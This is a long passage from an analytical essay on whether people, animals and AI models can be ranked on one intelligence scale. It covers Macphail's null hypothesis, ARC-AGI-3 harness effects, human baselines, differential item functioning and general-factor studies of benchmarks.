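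Macphail answered that a contextual variable can affect one task but not another. In one experiment, some pigeons chose between two lit keys and others between two lit food trays. The tray group made slightly more errors than the key group while learning a colour rule, but far fewer once the experimenters began reversing the rule. The ranking of the two groups therefore depended on the task, even though both were the same species.

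Thomas also complained that Macphail was asking for the kind of evidence that is hardest to publish. Only consistent failures could refute the null hypothesis, and journals are reluctant to publish failures. A journal had turned down Thomas's own study of rats, and he suspected that other researchers had similar unpublished results.

Later researchers have found better evidence that species differ. Bastos and Taylor (2020), in *Macphail's Null Hypothesis of Vertebrate Intelligence*, argue that if contextual variables explained every difference in performance, more distantly related species should differ more, because it is harder to design one test that suits both. But apes, parrots and crows can work out where a hidden object has gone after someone moves it inside a container, while several closer relatives of each can't. Lemurs, for example, can follow food that they see moving but not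 food moved inside a container. Their success on the visible version provides a baseline, because it shows that they want the food and understand the basic procedure.

The same review gives an example of a setting that misled researchers. In one test, a person repeatedly puts food in one place and then, in full view, moves it to another. New Caledonian crows did badly, apparently because they couldn't resist going to the old place. After the experimenters trained them to follow human hands, they did about as well as great apes.

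Pigeons needed different training from monkeys to do as well on a matching test. *Are There Differences in "Intelligence" Between Nonhuman Species?* (Colombo and Scarf, 2020) describes experiments in which an animal sees a sample picture and has to choose the matching one from a pair. Researchers then switch to new pictures to see whether the animal has learned the idea of "same" or just memorised the old arrangements. Pigeons often failed until researchers made them peck the sample 20 times before the choices appeared and trained them with three pictures instead of two, which raised the number of arrangements to memorise from four to 12. With both changes, the pigeons' results were indistinguishable from those of monkeys, which had needed only one response to the sample and two pictures.

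Colombo and Scarf conclude that species differ mainly in how carefully the experimenter has to choose the setting. This seems right, and it weakens the contrast between system and setting, because a pigeon's need for 20 pecks where a monkey needs one is a fact about pigeons. If two animals have equal best scores, but one succeeds in nearly any setting and the other in only one, the first has something the second lacks.

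A defender of the null hypothesis can always suggest another setting. Macphail himself wrote in 1985 that there is "no finite catalogue of potentially relevant contextual variables". Zentall (2021), in *Macphail (1987) Revisited*, is sympathetic to the hypothesis but suspects that nobody could show it to be false, since researchers can't be certain they have found the right conditions for a species. A ranking can therefore cover only a stated list of settings, which somebody has to write down before the experiments begin.

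### The same mistake with language models

The cognitive scientist Chaz Firestone (2020) raised this problem for AI in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*. He recommends giving machines human limitations, giving people the machines' limitations, or adapting the task to each. For instance, image classifiers sometimes label a meaningless pattern as a familiar object, which makes them look very unlike people. But a classifier has to pick a label from a fixed list, while a person can say "that's just a pattern." When Firestone and a colleague made people choose from a list too, participants tended to pick the label the machine had picked.

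Andrew Lampinen, a researcher at DeepMind, found a similar mismatch in a test of grammar. In "The dogs that the boy near the gates feeds are asleep", the verb "feeds" has to agree with "boy", although "gates" is closer. Yair Lakretz and colleagues had reported that people handled difficult sentences of this type better than language models, which did worse than chance on the hardest ones. In *Can language models handle recursively nested grammatical structures?* (2024), Lampinen points out that the people had received instructions and practice with feedback, while the models had received neither. When he put a few examples before the questions, a large model did better than the people had, and also handled more deeply nested sentences. His reanalysis of the human data suggested that people may have done no better than chance on the hardest sentences when they started.

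The original experiment compared people who had help with models that had none. When both had help, the models were ahead. This reversed the order of people and models, but it doesn't show that the order depends on the setting, which is what Barack and Jaegle need. Showing that would also require comparing people and models without any help, and Lampinen's reanalysis gives some reason to think people might not have been far ahead there either.

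Millière and Rathkopf describe two biases that lead to such mistakes. One is to assume that a model's failure shows a lack of competence, when the cause may be the format of the question or too little room to write out intermediate steps. The other is to dismiss a model's success because it reached the answer in a way a human would not. They recommend checking suspected obstacles by experiment, including studies of what happens inside the model. Without such checks, people could excuse any failure by citing the first bias, just as they could by citing contextual variables in Macphail's field.

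The language models in these studies are now several generations old, and current ones don't need help with nested sentences. Evaluators still disagree about which test conditions are fair, but they now disagree about the harness rather than the wording of the question.

### One model in two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal by trying things. Finishing levels in fewer actions earns a higher score. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8%, and OpenAI looked into why.

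According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, though the model could still see its past moves and some brief notes. Once the history grew past 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised long histories instead of cutting them off, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text.

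OpenAI has an interest in high scores for its own models, but ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, has since found an even larger effect with GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for two harnesses on its semi-private games. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes the model keeps. The Provider Adapter harness uses the company's own memory system, which preserves the model's reasoning and condenses long histories.

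| Astra's reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra's highest scores are 62.7% in the Standard harness and 99.9% in the Provider Adapter, but they come from different levels of reasoning effort. At maximum effort in both, Astra scores 35.9 points higher in the Provider Adapter. It does far better there with no reasoning effort than it does in the Standard harness with maximum effort. The 99.9% run also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with about $26,000 for the 62.7% run.

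TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* examines a popular claim that Astra had scored 99.9% against Sol's 7.8%, which TNW, a technology news site, had itself repeated. Astra's score came from the Provider Adapter and Sol's from the Standard harness. When both use the Standard harness, Astra still ranks well above Sol, with 62.7% against 7.8%. Astra's 62.7% is also well above the 38.3% that Sol reached with OpenAI's improved settings, though on different games.

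Other pairs are harder to judge. Strands Agents, which makes harness software, says that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95% with its product, against 30.16% on the official leaderboard. This is a company's claim about its own product, so it warrants caution until someone independent repeats the test. If it is right, Astra scores more than twice as high as Opus 5 in the Standard harness, but the two are practically level when each has a harness that suits it. A test on which both get nearly full marks can't show which is better, so this result doesn't reverse their ranking.

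ARC Prize reports scores from both harnesses because they measure different things. The Standard harness compares models under the same minimal conditions, and ARC Prize thinks a future artificial general intelligence should succeed under them. The Provider Adapter shows what a model can do with the memory its makers designed for it. The Provider Adapter seems fairer for comparing models with people in at least one respect, because a human player remembers why she made her last move without having to write it down.

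ARC Prize also let Astra write and run its own code in a third harness. In a maze game with guards, the model built separate programs for navigating, fighting, and predicting the guards' movements. ARC Prize treats these results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, because the human testers could not run code and did not even have a scratch pad. A company's memory system is also software outside the network, but ARC Prize counts it as part of the model, probably because memory replaces something people have in their heads.

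### The human score moves too

ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public without selecting them for skill at puzzles. They attempted about nine games each in a 90-minute session and earned $115, plus $5 for each game they completed. The human baseline for a level is the median number of actions among the players who completed it. In the Provider Adapter, Astra at maximum effort used fewer actions than this baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average.

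Leaving out the people who failed makes the baseline harder to beat. The payments may have made it easier to beat, because they gave testers a reason to finish games but no direct reason to use fewer actions. Some testers might have used fewer if each action had cost them money. Animal psychologists have the same problem with rewards.

ARC Prize's statement that humans can solve 100% of the games doesn't describe a typical person. OpenAI estimates from the official game logs that the average tester would score 48%. By that estimate, Astra beats the average tester at all six levels of effort in the Provider Adapter, but only at the three highest in the Standard harness. The comparison is rough, because the estimate comes from OpenAI and Astra's scores are for the semi-private games. But it suggests that the choice of harness can determine whether a machine ranks above or below a person.

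Many human baselines are much less careful than this one. Romero and colleagues summarise a 2025 review by Kevin Wei and colleagues, which found baselines that used small samples of whoever was easy to recruit, gave people and models different questions, or reported no uncertainty. Leaving out the uncertainty can mislead readers. Suppose 20 people average 70% on a test, with a standard deviation of 15 points. The average for the whole group they represent could plausibly be between about 63% and 77%. A model that scored 74% could be reported as beating humans, though the evidence wouldn't show that it had.

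Choosing skilled people doesn't remove the problem either. On the internal METR tasks where contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers, a model with a one-hour time horizon by contractors' times would have a horizon of only 3 to 12 minutes by maintainers' times. That is a difference of 2.3 to 4.2 doublings, or about seven months to a year of progress at the fastest of METR's three rates. (The gap should be smaller for tasks that nobody has seen before, since there is less for a maintainer to know.)

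Familiarity with a project can also produce the kind of reversal that Barack and Jaegle predict. Suppose two equally good programmers each maintain a different project. Each would probably be several times faster than the other on their own code, so who was faster would depend on the project. Employers still compare programmers, and they have two reasonable ways to choose between them. They can test general skill by giving both candidates a project that neither has seen, or they can hire the one who already knows the code and will be most useful next week.

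### From tests to work

A workplace differs from a test in more ways than two harnesses differ from each other. Tests usually give the system a clear goal, all the files it needs and an automatic way to check the answer. At work, someone has to decide what is worth doing, get other people to agree and deal with the consequences if it goes wrong.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that after developers began using AI, coding activity rose by up to 180% but software releases rose by only 30%, with no corresponding rise in downloads (reported by MIT Sloan in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*).

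Simple arithmetic could explain part of this gap. Suppose writing code takes 36% of the work on a release and AI makes that part 2.8 times as fast, while everything else takes as long as before. The total time falls to 0.64 + 0.36 ÷ 2.8, or about 77% of what it was, so the same team can make about 1.3 times as many releases. On this account, AI's ability to write code carries over fully to the workplace, but the other 64% of the work limits the increase in releases. The same figures would result if AI led developers to write a lot of code that wasn't worth releasing. We can't tell from the totals for activity and releases which explanation is right. The 180% figure is also the top of a range.

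It is harder to blame slow colleagues for the lack of extra downloads. People may not have wanted the additional software, or they may have had only so much time for new programs, however good. In the second case, improving the model wouldn't have helped.

These results are a good reason not to treat a gain on a coding test as an equal gain in useful software. They also fit the idea that output is the product of a larger system that includes developers, companies and users. But they don't show that model rankings reverse at work. To test that, researchers would have to give similar teams different models and see whether the higher-scoring model led to fewer or worse releases.

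### Varying the system and the setting together

The variation in ARC Prize's 12 scores for Astra can be divided up in the same way as for the imaginary agents at the start of this section. The harness accounts for about 85% of the variation, reasoning effort for 8%, and the interaction between them for 7%. Because the scores all come from one model, they can't show how much difference another model would make, or whether the order of two models would change. The user also sets the reasoning effort, so the calculation compares two parts of the setup.

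A better experiment would give the same tasks to several models and several groups of people. It would test every model in the same settings, which might include a generic harness, each company's own harness and a harness with code. People would need matching conditions. One group could play as ARC Prize's testers did, another could use a scratch pad, and a third could write programs.

Researchers could even test people in something like the Standard harness. One person could play for a few moves, write down whatever seemed important and hand the notes to a stranger, who would continue the game without knowing what the first player had been thinking. If scores fell from 48% to 10%, much of Astra's difficulty in that harness would look like the ordinary effect of losing one's memory. If they hardly fell, people would have an advantage that didn't show up with the Provider Adapter, perhaps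 a better sense of what to write down.

The researchers would then report how much of the variation comes from the test-taker, the setting and their interaction. These shares depend on which settings are on the list. Adding one in which nobody can see the screen would make the setting look far more important, without showing anything useful about people or machines. The shares also depend on the scale. Suppose a better harness raises one model from 50% to 73% and another from 88% to 95%. In percentage points, the gains are 23 and 7, which looks like an interaction. In log-odds, both models gain about 1, and the interaction almost disappears.

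Reversals don't have this weakness. If one test-taker is ahead in one setting and behind in another, stretching the scale can't change that, as long as higher scores stay higher. The researchers should therefore also count how many pairs of test-takers change order. They would have to repeat each test several times, because close scores can swap places by luck, and leave out tasks on which nearly everyone gets full marks.

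If hardly any pairs changed order, it would be reasonable to attribute the ranking to the test-takers and treat the setting as a condition that raises or lowers everyone's score. Frequent reversals would mean, as Barack and Jaegle believe, that a ranking is worthless unless it names the setting. The answer might also depend on which test-takers are compared. Models from different companies have similar designs and training, so they may respond to a new harness in much the same way and keep their order. People differ from all of them in memory, senses and tools, so reversals are more likely between a person and a model than between two models.

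## Whether tasks that are hard for people are hard for machines

A single scale can rank people and machines together only if the questions that few people can answer are also, at least roughly, the ones that few machines can answer. Similarly, a single height can describe a high-jumper's ability only because higher bars are harder for every jumper. If people and machines find different questions hard, the examiner's choice of questions can reverse the ranking, even when the test setting stays the same.

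### Equal totals, opposite mistakes

Suppose 100 people and 100 models take a test with four questions.

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Question 4 | Average total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 90% | 80% | 20% | 10% | 2.0 |
| Models | 10% | 20% | 80% | 90% | 2.0 |

The totals are equal, but people and the models do well on different questions. Two more questions like the first would put people ahead by 3.8 to 2.2, and two more like the last would put the models ahead by the same margin.

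A test has measurement invariance if it measures the same thing in the same way in both groups. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) calls this a necessary condition for valid comparisons between populations. The usual definition starts from a formula for each question:

score on question i = τ_i + λ_i × ability + error

- λ_i (lambda) is the loading, or how much the score rises with each unit of ability.
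- τ_i (tau) is the intercept, the expected score of a test-taker whose ability is zero on the chosen scale.

Researchers can compare the two groups' levels of ability if the loadings and intercepts are the same in both groups. If only the loadings are the same, the groups' scores are like readings from two thermometers with degrees of equal size, one of which reads too high by an unknown amount. The readings show how much each room has warmed, but not which room is warmer.

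A question shows differential item functioning (DIF) if test-takers of equal ability from different groups have different chances of answering it correctly. Exam boards look for DIF to find unfair questions, such as a maths problem that second-language speakers get wrong because of its wording, even though they could do the maths.

Nobody can observe ability directly, so statisticians usually match test-takers by their scores on the rest of the test. Suppose 80% of people and 40% of models answer a particular question correctly, among those who got 15 other questions right. The people's odds of success are 4 and the models' are 2/3, so the odds ratio is 6. Statisticians commonly treat a ratio of 2 or more as large and one below 1.5 as negligible. The Mantel–Haenszel method combines these ratios across all score levels. Logistic regression can also detect a question that favours machines among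 weak test-takers and people among strong ones.

Matching works only if the rest of the test is mostly fair. In the four-question example, a person and a model with the same score on the other questions don't have the same ability in any useful sense. Matching on the rest of the test also makes the advantages and disadvantages roughly cancel out. DIF can therefore show which questions are unusual for one group, but it can't show that a whole test favours that group.

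### Evidence for a shared order

METR's time horizons depend on tasks having the same order of difficulty for people and models. Its results partly support this, since models succeed less often on tasks that take people longer. Romero and colleagues cite this pattern as evidence that people's and machines' errors are correlated, given a good measure of difficulty. But the pattern is much clearer for averages over many tasks than for single tasks, as GPT-5's mixed results on tasks of similar length showed.

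The best evidence from outside software work comes from Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*. They tested 32 models released between 2020 and 2023 on sums, anagrams, geography, science questions and practical jobs such as rearranging a timetable. For most of the tasks, they looked for a simple feature that matched how hard people expected a question to be, such as the number of letters in an anagram. They then converted that feature into the percentage of average people expected to fail, which is 18% for the anagram "efe" and 97% for "elmtweoascnednkg" (acknowledgements).

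Every model succeeded less often as the human difficulty rating rose. The correlations were high except for one family of models on addition. Zhou and colleagues chose the features that best matched people's expectations, not those that best predicted the models' success, so the result isn't circular.

However, each correlation covers only one type of task. Longer sums give both people and models more chances to slip, so it is not very surprising that both find them harder. A common scale also has to compare the difficulty of different types of task, such as sums and anagrams. People expected a sum of two numbers with 20 and 22 digits to be about as hard as the "acknowledgements" anagram. A calculator would make the sum trivial for a model but wouldn't help it with the anagram.

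*Event knowledge in large language models* (2022) compared people and five language models on judging which of two sentences describes a more plausible event. The difficulty of a pair for people correlated moderately with its difficulty for the models. Some of the models' errors were on pairs where people also disagreed with the answer key. Others were on pairs where people agreed with it, including one about teaching a trainee that people found obvious but most of the models got wrong.

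Test developers could save money by trying out new questions on models instead of students. But according to *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026), models' pass rates and the difficulties estimated from them differ systematically from people's. Models also vary less than people do. When nearly all of them answer the easy questions correctly, their answers can't show which of those questions is easier.

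The same paper cites a more encouraging result by Hoyl (2026). Features of a model's working, such as the number of steps and the misconceptions it might involve, predicted how hard people would find new maths problems. Researchers may therefore still be able to learn what people find hard from a model that gets full marks, but only by looking at its working.

### Easy questions that models get wrong

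Zhou and colleagues found that models made more errors on harder questions but still failed some very easy ones. Even at the easiest level, no LLaMA model answered 60% of questions correctly. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 mainly on questions of medium or high difficulty. A model that could add 50-digit numbers might fail when asked to "Add 3913 and 92" but succeed when given "3913 + 92 =".

These models are now several generations old, and the study left out models that used tools or sophisticated reasoning techniques. Some of the failures on easy tasks have since disappeared. Earlier models often miscounted the letters in a word, but *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) notes that reasoning models count them correctly.

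Other failures came from the tests. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) checked models' errors by hand and cleaned up a set of simple benchmarks. Bad questions or wrong answer keys accounted for more than half of the supposed errors on most of the original benchmarks, and for 93% on one. But even after the cleaning, almost every model made mistakes on almost every benchmark.

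Newer models can also be less reliable than their average scores suggest. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025) reports that GPT-5 followed word-count instructions 96% of the time by the ordinary measure and 88% by a stricter one. The weaker Qwen3-32B scored 83% and 40%.

*Wrong and More Confident* (2026), a field experiment with a graduate economics exam, reports that adding a red herring reduced models' accuracy by about 13 percentage points on average, and by 21 points on problems that a model otherwise solved at least half the time. Accuracy fell most on the problems that the models had rated easy. The models could identify the hardest problems, but their ratings of the rest barely correlated with their success.

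Irrelevant details mislead people too, so this result shows a difference between people and machines only if students lose fewer marks on the same versions, or lose them on different problems. It does suggest that how easy a problem is for a model is not very stable, since an irrelevant sentence can change it.

The order of difficulty for machines also changes from one generation to the next. GPT-6 Astra did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol on ARC-AGI-3 in the same harness, while the games remained as hard for people as before. A list of tasks that are easy for people and hard for machines can go out of date within months, and so can any scale based on it.

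### One chemistry test for students and chatbots

Zeinfeld, Strugatski and colleagues (2026) believe their paper, *Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning*, is the first to use DIF analysis on chatbots' test answers. They used a 22-question chemistry test that 931 high-school students had taken and the 40-question quantitative section of a university entrance exam that more than 4,800 people had taken. They gave each test 20 times to an older and a newer chatbot from each of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, for a total of 120 sets of answers per test.

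The students and the chatbots had similar averages on the chemistry test, 71% and 76%, but their results on seven of the questions look very different.

| Chemistry question | Students | Chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 55% | 100% |
| 17 | 48% | 98% |
| 16 | 43% | 92% |
| 8 | 97% | 99% |
| 6 | 92% | 48% |
| 15 | 78% | 37% |
| 22 | 66% | 24% |

Across all 22 questions, the rank correlation between the students' and the chatbots' results is only about 0.05, where 1 would mean the same order of difficulty and 0 would mean no relation. On this test, knowing which questions students found hard would barely help predict which ones the chatbots would miss.

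Logistic regression flagged ten of the 22 chemistry questions and ten of the 40 entrance-exam questions. Two chemistry experts then examined flagged questions from the chemistry test. The chatbots had an advantage on questions that could trap students with a common misconception, such as that table salt consists of atoms. They also did well when a question required strict use of a rule, such as the conservation of mass. They were at a disadvantage with diagrams, subtle wording and some long calculations. These explanations are tentative because the experts knew which group each question favoured before they looked for reasons, and they didn't examine the unflagged questions for comparison.

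Zeinfeld and colleagues checked how often their method raised false alarms by repeating the analysis 50 times for each test with random students in place of the chatbots. Logistic regression never flagged an entrance-exam question. It repeatedly flagged three chemistry questions, but these were poor questions that hardly distinguished strong students from weak ones.

The simpler Mantel–Haenszel method raised many more false alarms. In the published tables, its results are also the opposite of logistic regression's about which side a question favoured, for all 20 questions that both methods flagged. The Mantel–Haenszel labels were probably reversed by mistake. That would explain why every result is opposite, and why the eight chemistry questions on which the method supposedly shows a chatbot advantage are exactly the eight on which students scored higher.

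A bigger problem is that the 120 sets of answers came from only six chatbots, so they are not independent. If one chatbot misreads a diagram, it may misread it in most of its 20 attempts. The check with random students can't detect this, because it replaces the chatbots' repeated attempts with answers from many different people. The results are good evidence about these six chatbots but much weaker evidence about machines in general.

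The averages are also hard to interpret because they combine older and newer chatbots. A 48% success rate on question 6 could mean that the newer ones nearly always passed and the older ones nearly always failed. Such a split can't explain the result on question 22. Even if the older chatbots always failed that question, the newer ones passed it only 48% of the time, assuming both generations counted equally in the average.

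The test format may also explain some of the differences. The chatbots received a whole test as a PDF and had to return a list of final answers, which may have made them less likely to work through the longer calculations. Researchers could separate the difficulty of the chemistry from that of the format by giving the chatbots one question at a time and asking them to show their working.

Other direct checks of invariance have used personality questionnaires. These don't measure ability, but they show how a test that works for people can stop working when it is given to models. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) describes a 2023 study in which Dorner and colleagues gave a personality questionnaire to three models. The models tended to agree with both a statement and its opposite. Their answers also didn't fall into the five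 groups of traits found in people's answers, even where the usual measure of consistency looked acceptable.

A test may not work the same way for all models. In *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026), models imitated people on a 44-question personality test. Between any two models given the same kind of information, 16 to 22 questions had different loadings (how strongly the answers were related to the trait being measured). If something similar happens with ability tests, showing that a test is fair between people and one model wouldn't show that it is fair between people and another model.

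### Whether abilities rise together

A single ranking could still be useful if systems that are better at one thing tend to be better at everything. This is roughly true of people. Someone with a large vocabulary will probably also have an above-average memory. The average correlation between different mental tests is about 0.45 to 0.50. The psychologist Charles Spearman noticed this pattern in 1904 and proposed a general factor, g, to explain it.

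Statisticians can extract a general factor from any set of tests whose scores are positively correlated. A common method, principal component analysis, is to calculate the weighted total of the scores that accounts for as much of their variation as possible. This total doesn't prove that one underlying ability causes the correlations, because many overlapping abilities could produce the same pattern.

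The more closely test scores correlate, the less the choice of weights matters. Take two tests with equally spread scores and a correlation of r. One examiner weights them equally, while another gives 90% of the weight to the first test. The correlation between the examiners' totals is:

√((0.5 + 0.5r) ÷ (0.82 + 0.18r))

If the tests are uncorrelated (r = 0), the two totals correlate at 0.78. If r is 0.73, the totals correlate at 0.95, and the examiners will disagree much less often about who did better. If r is 1, any positive weights give the same ranking.

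The figure of 0.73 comes from *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023). Ilić and Gignac collected the scores of 3,862 models from a public website and, after removing near-copies, had 591 models with scores on 12 tests of reasoning, mathematics, reading and knowledge. Every pair of tests correlated positively, from 0.35 to 0.99. The general factor accounted for 66% of the variation, compared with 40–50% in people.

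Some of the difference between models and people may come from the tests. Ilić and Gignac point out that models don't get tired, so they can take very long tests, whose scores contain less random error. The average correlation among the six shortest tests was 0.63, still higher than in people. None of the tests measured spatial ability, and a narrower set of tests tends to produce a stronger general factor.

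They also dropped some questions that higher-scoring models were no more likely to answer correctly than lower-scoring ones. This is normal and makes a test more consistent. But those questions are also the most likely to reveal an unusual order of difficulty, so the remaining scores may look a little tidier than they should.

Epoch AI finds strong correlations among newer benchmarks too, with a median of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between those in different categories. In its 2025 component analysis, *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the first component captured about half the variation in scores. The analyst filled in missing scores using the results of similar models, which may have made the data look more orderly.

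That analysis also found a weak second component, on which models scored higher if they did well at many-step tasks and lower if they did well at vision and advanced maths. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude. Epoch AI describes two possible explanations for the strong first component. One deep ability may improve everything, or developers may be working separately on many unrelated abilities because their customers want them all. Claude's strengths and weaknesses seem to match what Anthropic worked on, which slightly favours the second explanation.

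Researchers disagree on how many factors there are. According to the *ADELE technical blog*, a 2023 study by Burnell and colleagues found three: reasoning, comprehension and language modelling.

The general factor may also be getting weaker. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, grouped models by period and analysed four benchmarks in each. The first component accounted for 92% of the variation among models from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% among those from September 2024 onwards, when reasoning models arrived. If the factor is weakening, the choice of weights matters more for recent models than for older ones. But the later period had only four models with complete data, so one unusual model could have caused most of the drop.

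### Why the pattern among models may not include people

Models can have a general factor without having anything like human g. The simplest reason is that models improve over time. If developers improve two unrelated skills every year, this year's models will beat older ones at both, and the skills will correlate. Epoch AI warns that comparing models released years apart raises the correlations for this reason. Researchers can partly remove the effect by comparing only models released at about the same time, but this leaves them with small samples like Krakauer's.

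Models also resemble one another because they are trained in similar ways. Krakauer notes that their training texts overlap and that companies work to raise scores on benchmarks they know about. *Benchmarking five large language models in medical genetics* found that models from different families made identical mistakes on the hardest questions. Overlapping training texts are a likely explanation, though the study can't confirm it. Schoolchildren share textbooks too, but their reading usually overlaps much less than models' training texts do.

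Even with a perfect general factor among models and another among people, the two groups might still have no clear ranking. Suppose three models and two people take tests of algebra and diagram reading.

| | Algebra | Diagrams | Equal weights | 90% algebra | 90% diagrams |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 20 | 10 | 15.0 | 19.0 | 11.0 |
| Model 2 | 50 | 40 | 45.0 | 49.0 | 41.0 |
| Model 3 | 80 | 70 | 75.0 | 79.0 | 71.0 |
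| Person 1 | 30 | 85 | 57.5 | 35.5 | 79.5 |
| Person 2 | 40 | 95 | 67.5 | 45.5 | 89.5 |

The two tests correlate perfectly among the models, and also among the people, so no choice of weights changes the order within either group. But with 90% of the weight on algebra, both people rank below Model 2, and with 90% on diagrams, both rank above Model 3. Every model scores 10 points higher in algebra than in diagrams, while every person scores 55 points lower in algebra. In the invariance formula, the loadings are the same in both groups and the intercepts differ.

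Strong correlations among models are a good reason not to worry much about weights when comparing models with each other, but not when the comparison includes people.

Test results suggest that people and models have different patterns of strengths and weaknesses. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* describes the result of Hendrycks and colleagues' AGI test as a "jagged" profile, with strengths in knowledge-dense areas and a critical weakness in storing long-term memories. A person who earned full marks on some parts but couldn't form lasting memories would probably have a neurological disorder.

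This is evidence against a common pattern of abilities, but memory is one of the easiest parts of a model's setup to change, as Astra's results in two harnesses showed. Some of the unevenness in a profile may therefore come from the software a company supplies. Researchers should check whether a profile stays uneven when the model has better memory and tools.

### Testing for a shared order before comparing totals

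To find out whether tasks have the same order of difficulty for people and models, researchers would have to give both groups the same questions under matched conditions, as in the experiment with several harnesses. The questions should cover several types of task and be new to both groups, so that a model can't score well by remembering published answers.

The study would also have to be large. *Finding Words Associated with DIF* (2025) reports that each question needs hundreds, if not thousands, of test-takers in each group. Researchers could find that many people, but there may not be that many independent models. Ilić and Gignac started with 3,862 models and had 591 left after removing near-copies, and some of those probably still shared a common ancestor.

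Running one model hundreds of times would show precisely which questions are hard for that model. This is enough to compare people with that model, but a claim about machines in general requires testing models with different designs and training.

Researchers should test invariance before they compare totals, but they don't always do so. *Can Large Language Model-Generated Responses Support Assessment Development?* (2026) uses a scale calibrated on people to study models' answers, and acknowledges that it hasn't established invariance between people and models.

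If most questions were fair, researchers could use those to put people and models on one scale and measure how far each unusual question departs from it. If the questions fell into groups, such as diagrams and rule-based problems, and people and models shared an order of difficulty within each group, researchers could score each group separately. If they shared no order even within the groups, a total would still count correct answers, but it couldn't predict which other questions a person or a model would get right.

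Examiners shouldn't delete every question that shows differential item functioning (DIF), because such a question isn't always unfair. A machine that can't read a diagram may be worse at chemistry in a way that matters in a laboratory. If examiners removed all the diagrams, people and machines might fail the same remaining questions, but only because the test no longer covered something people do better.
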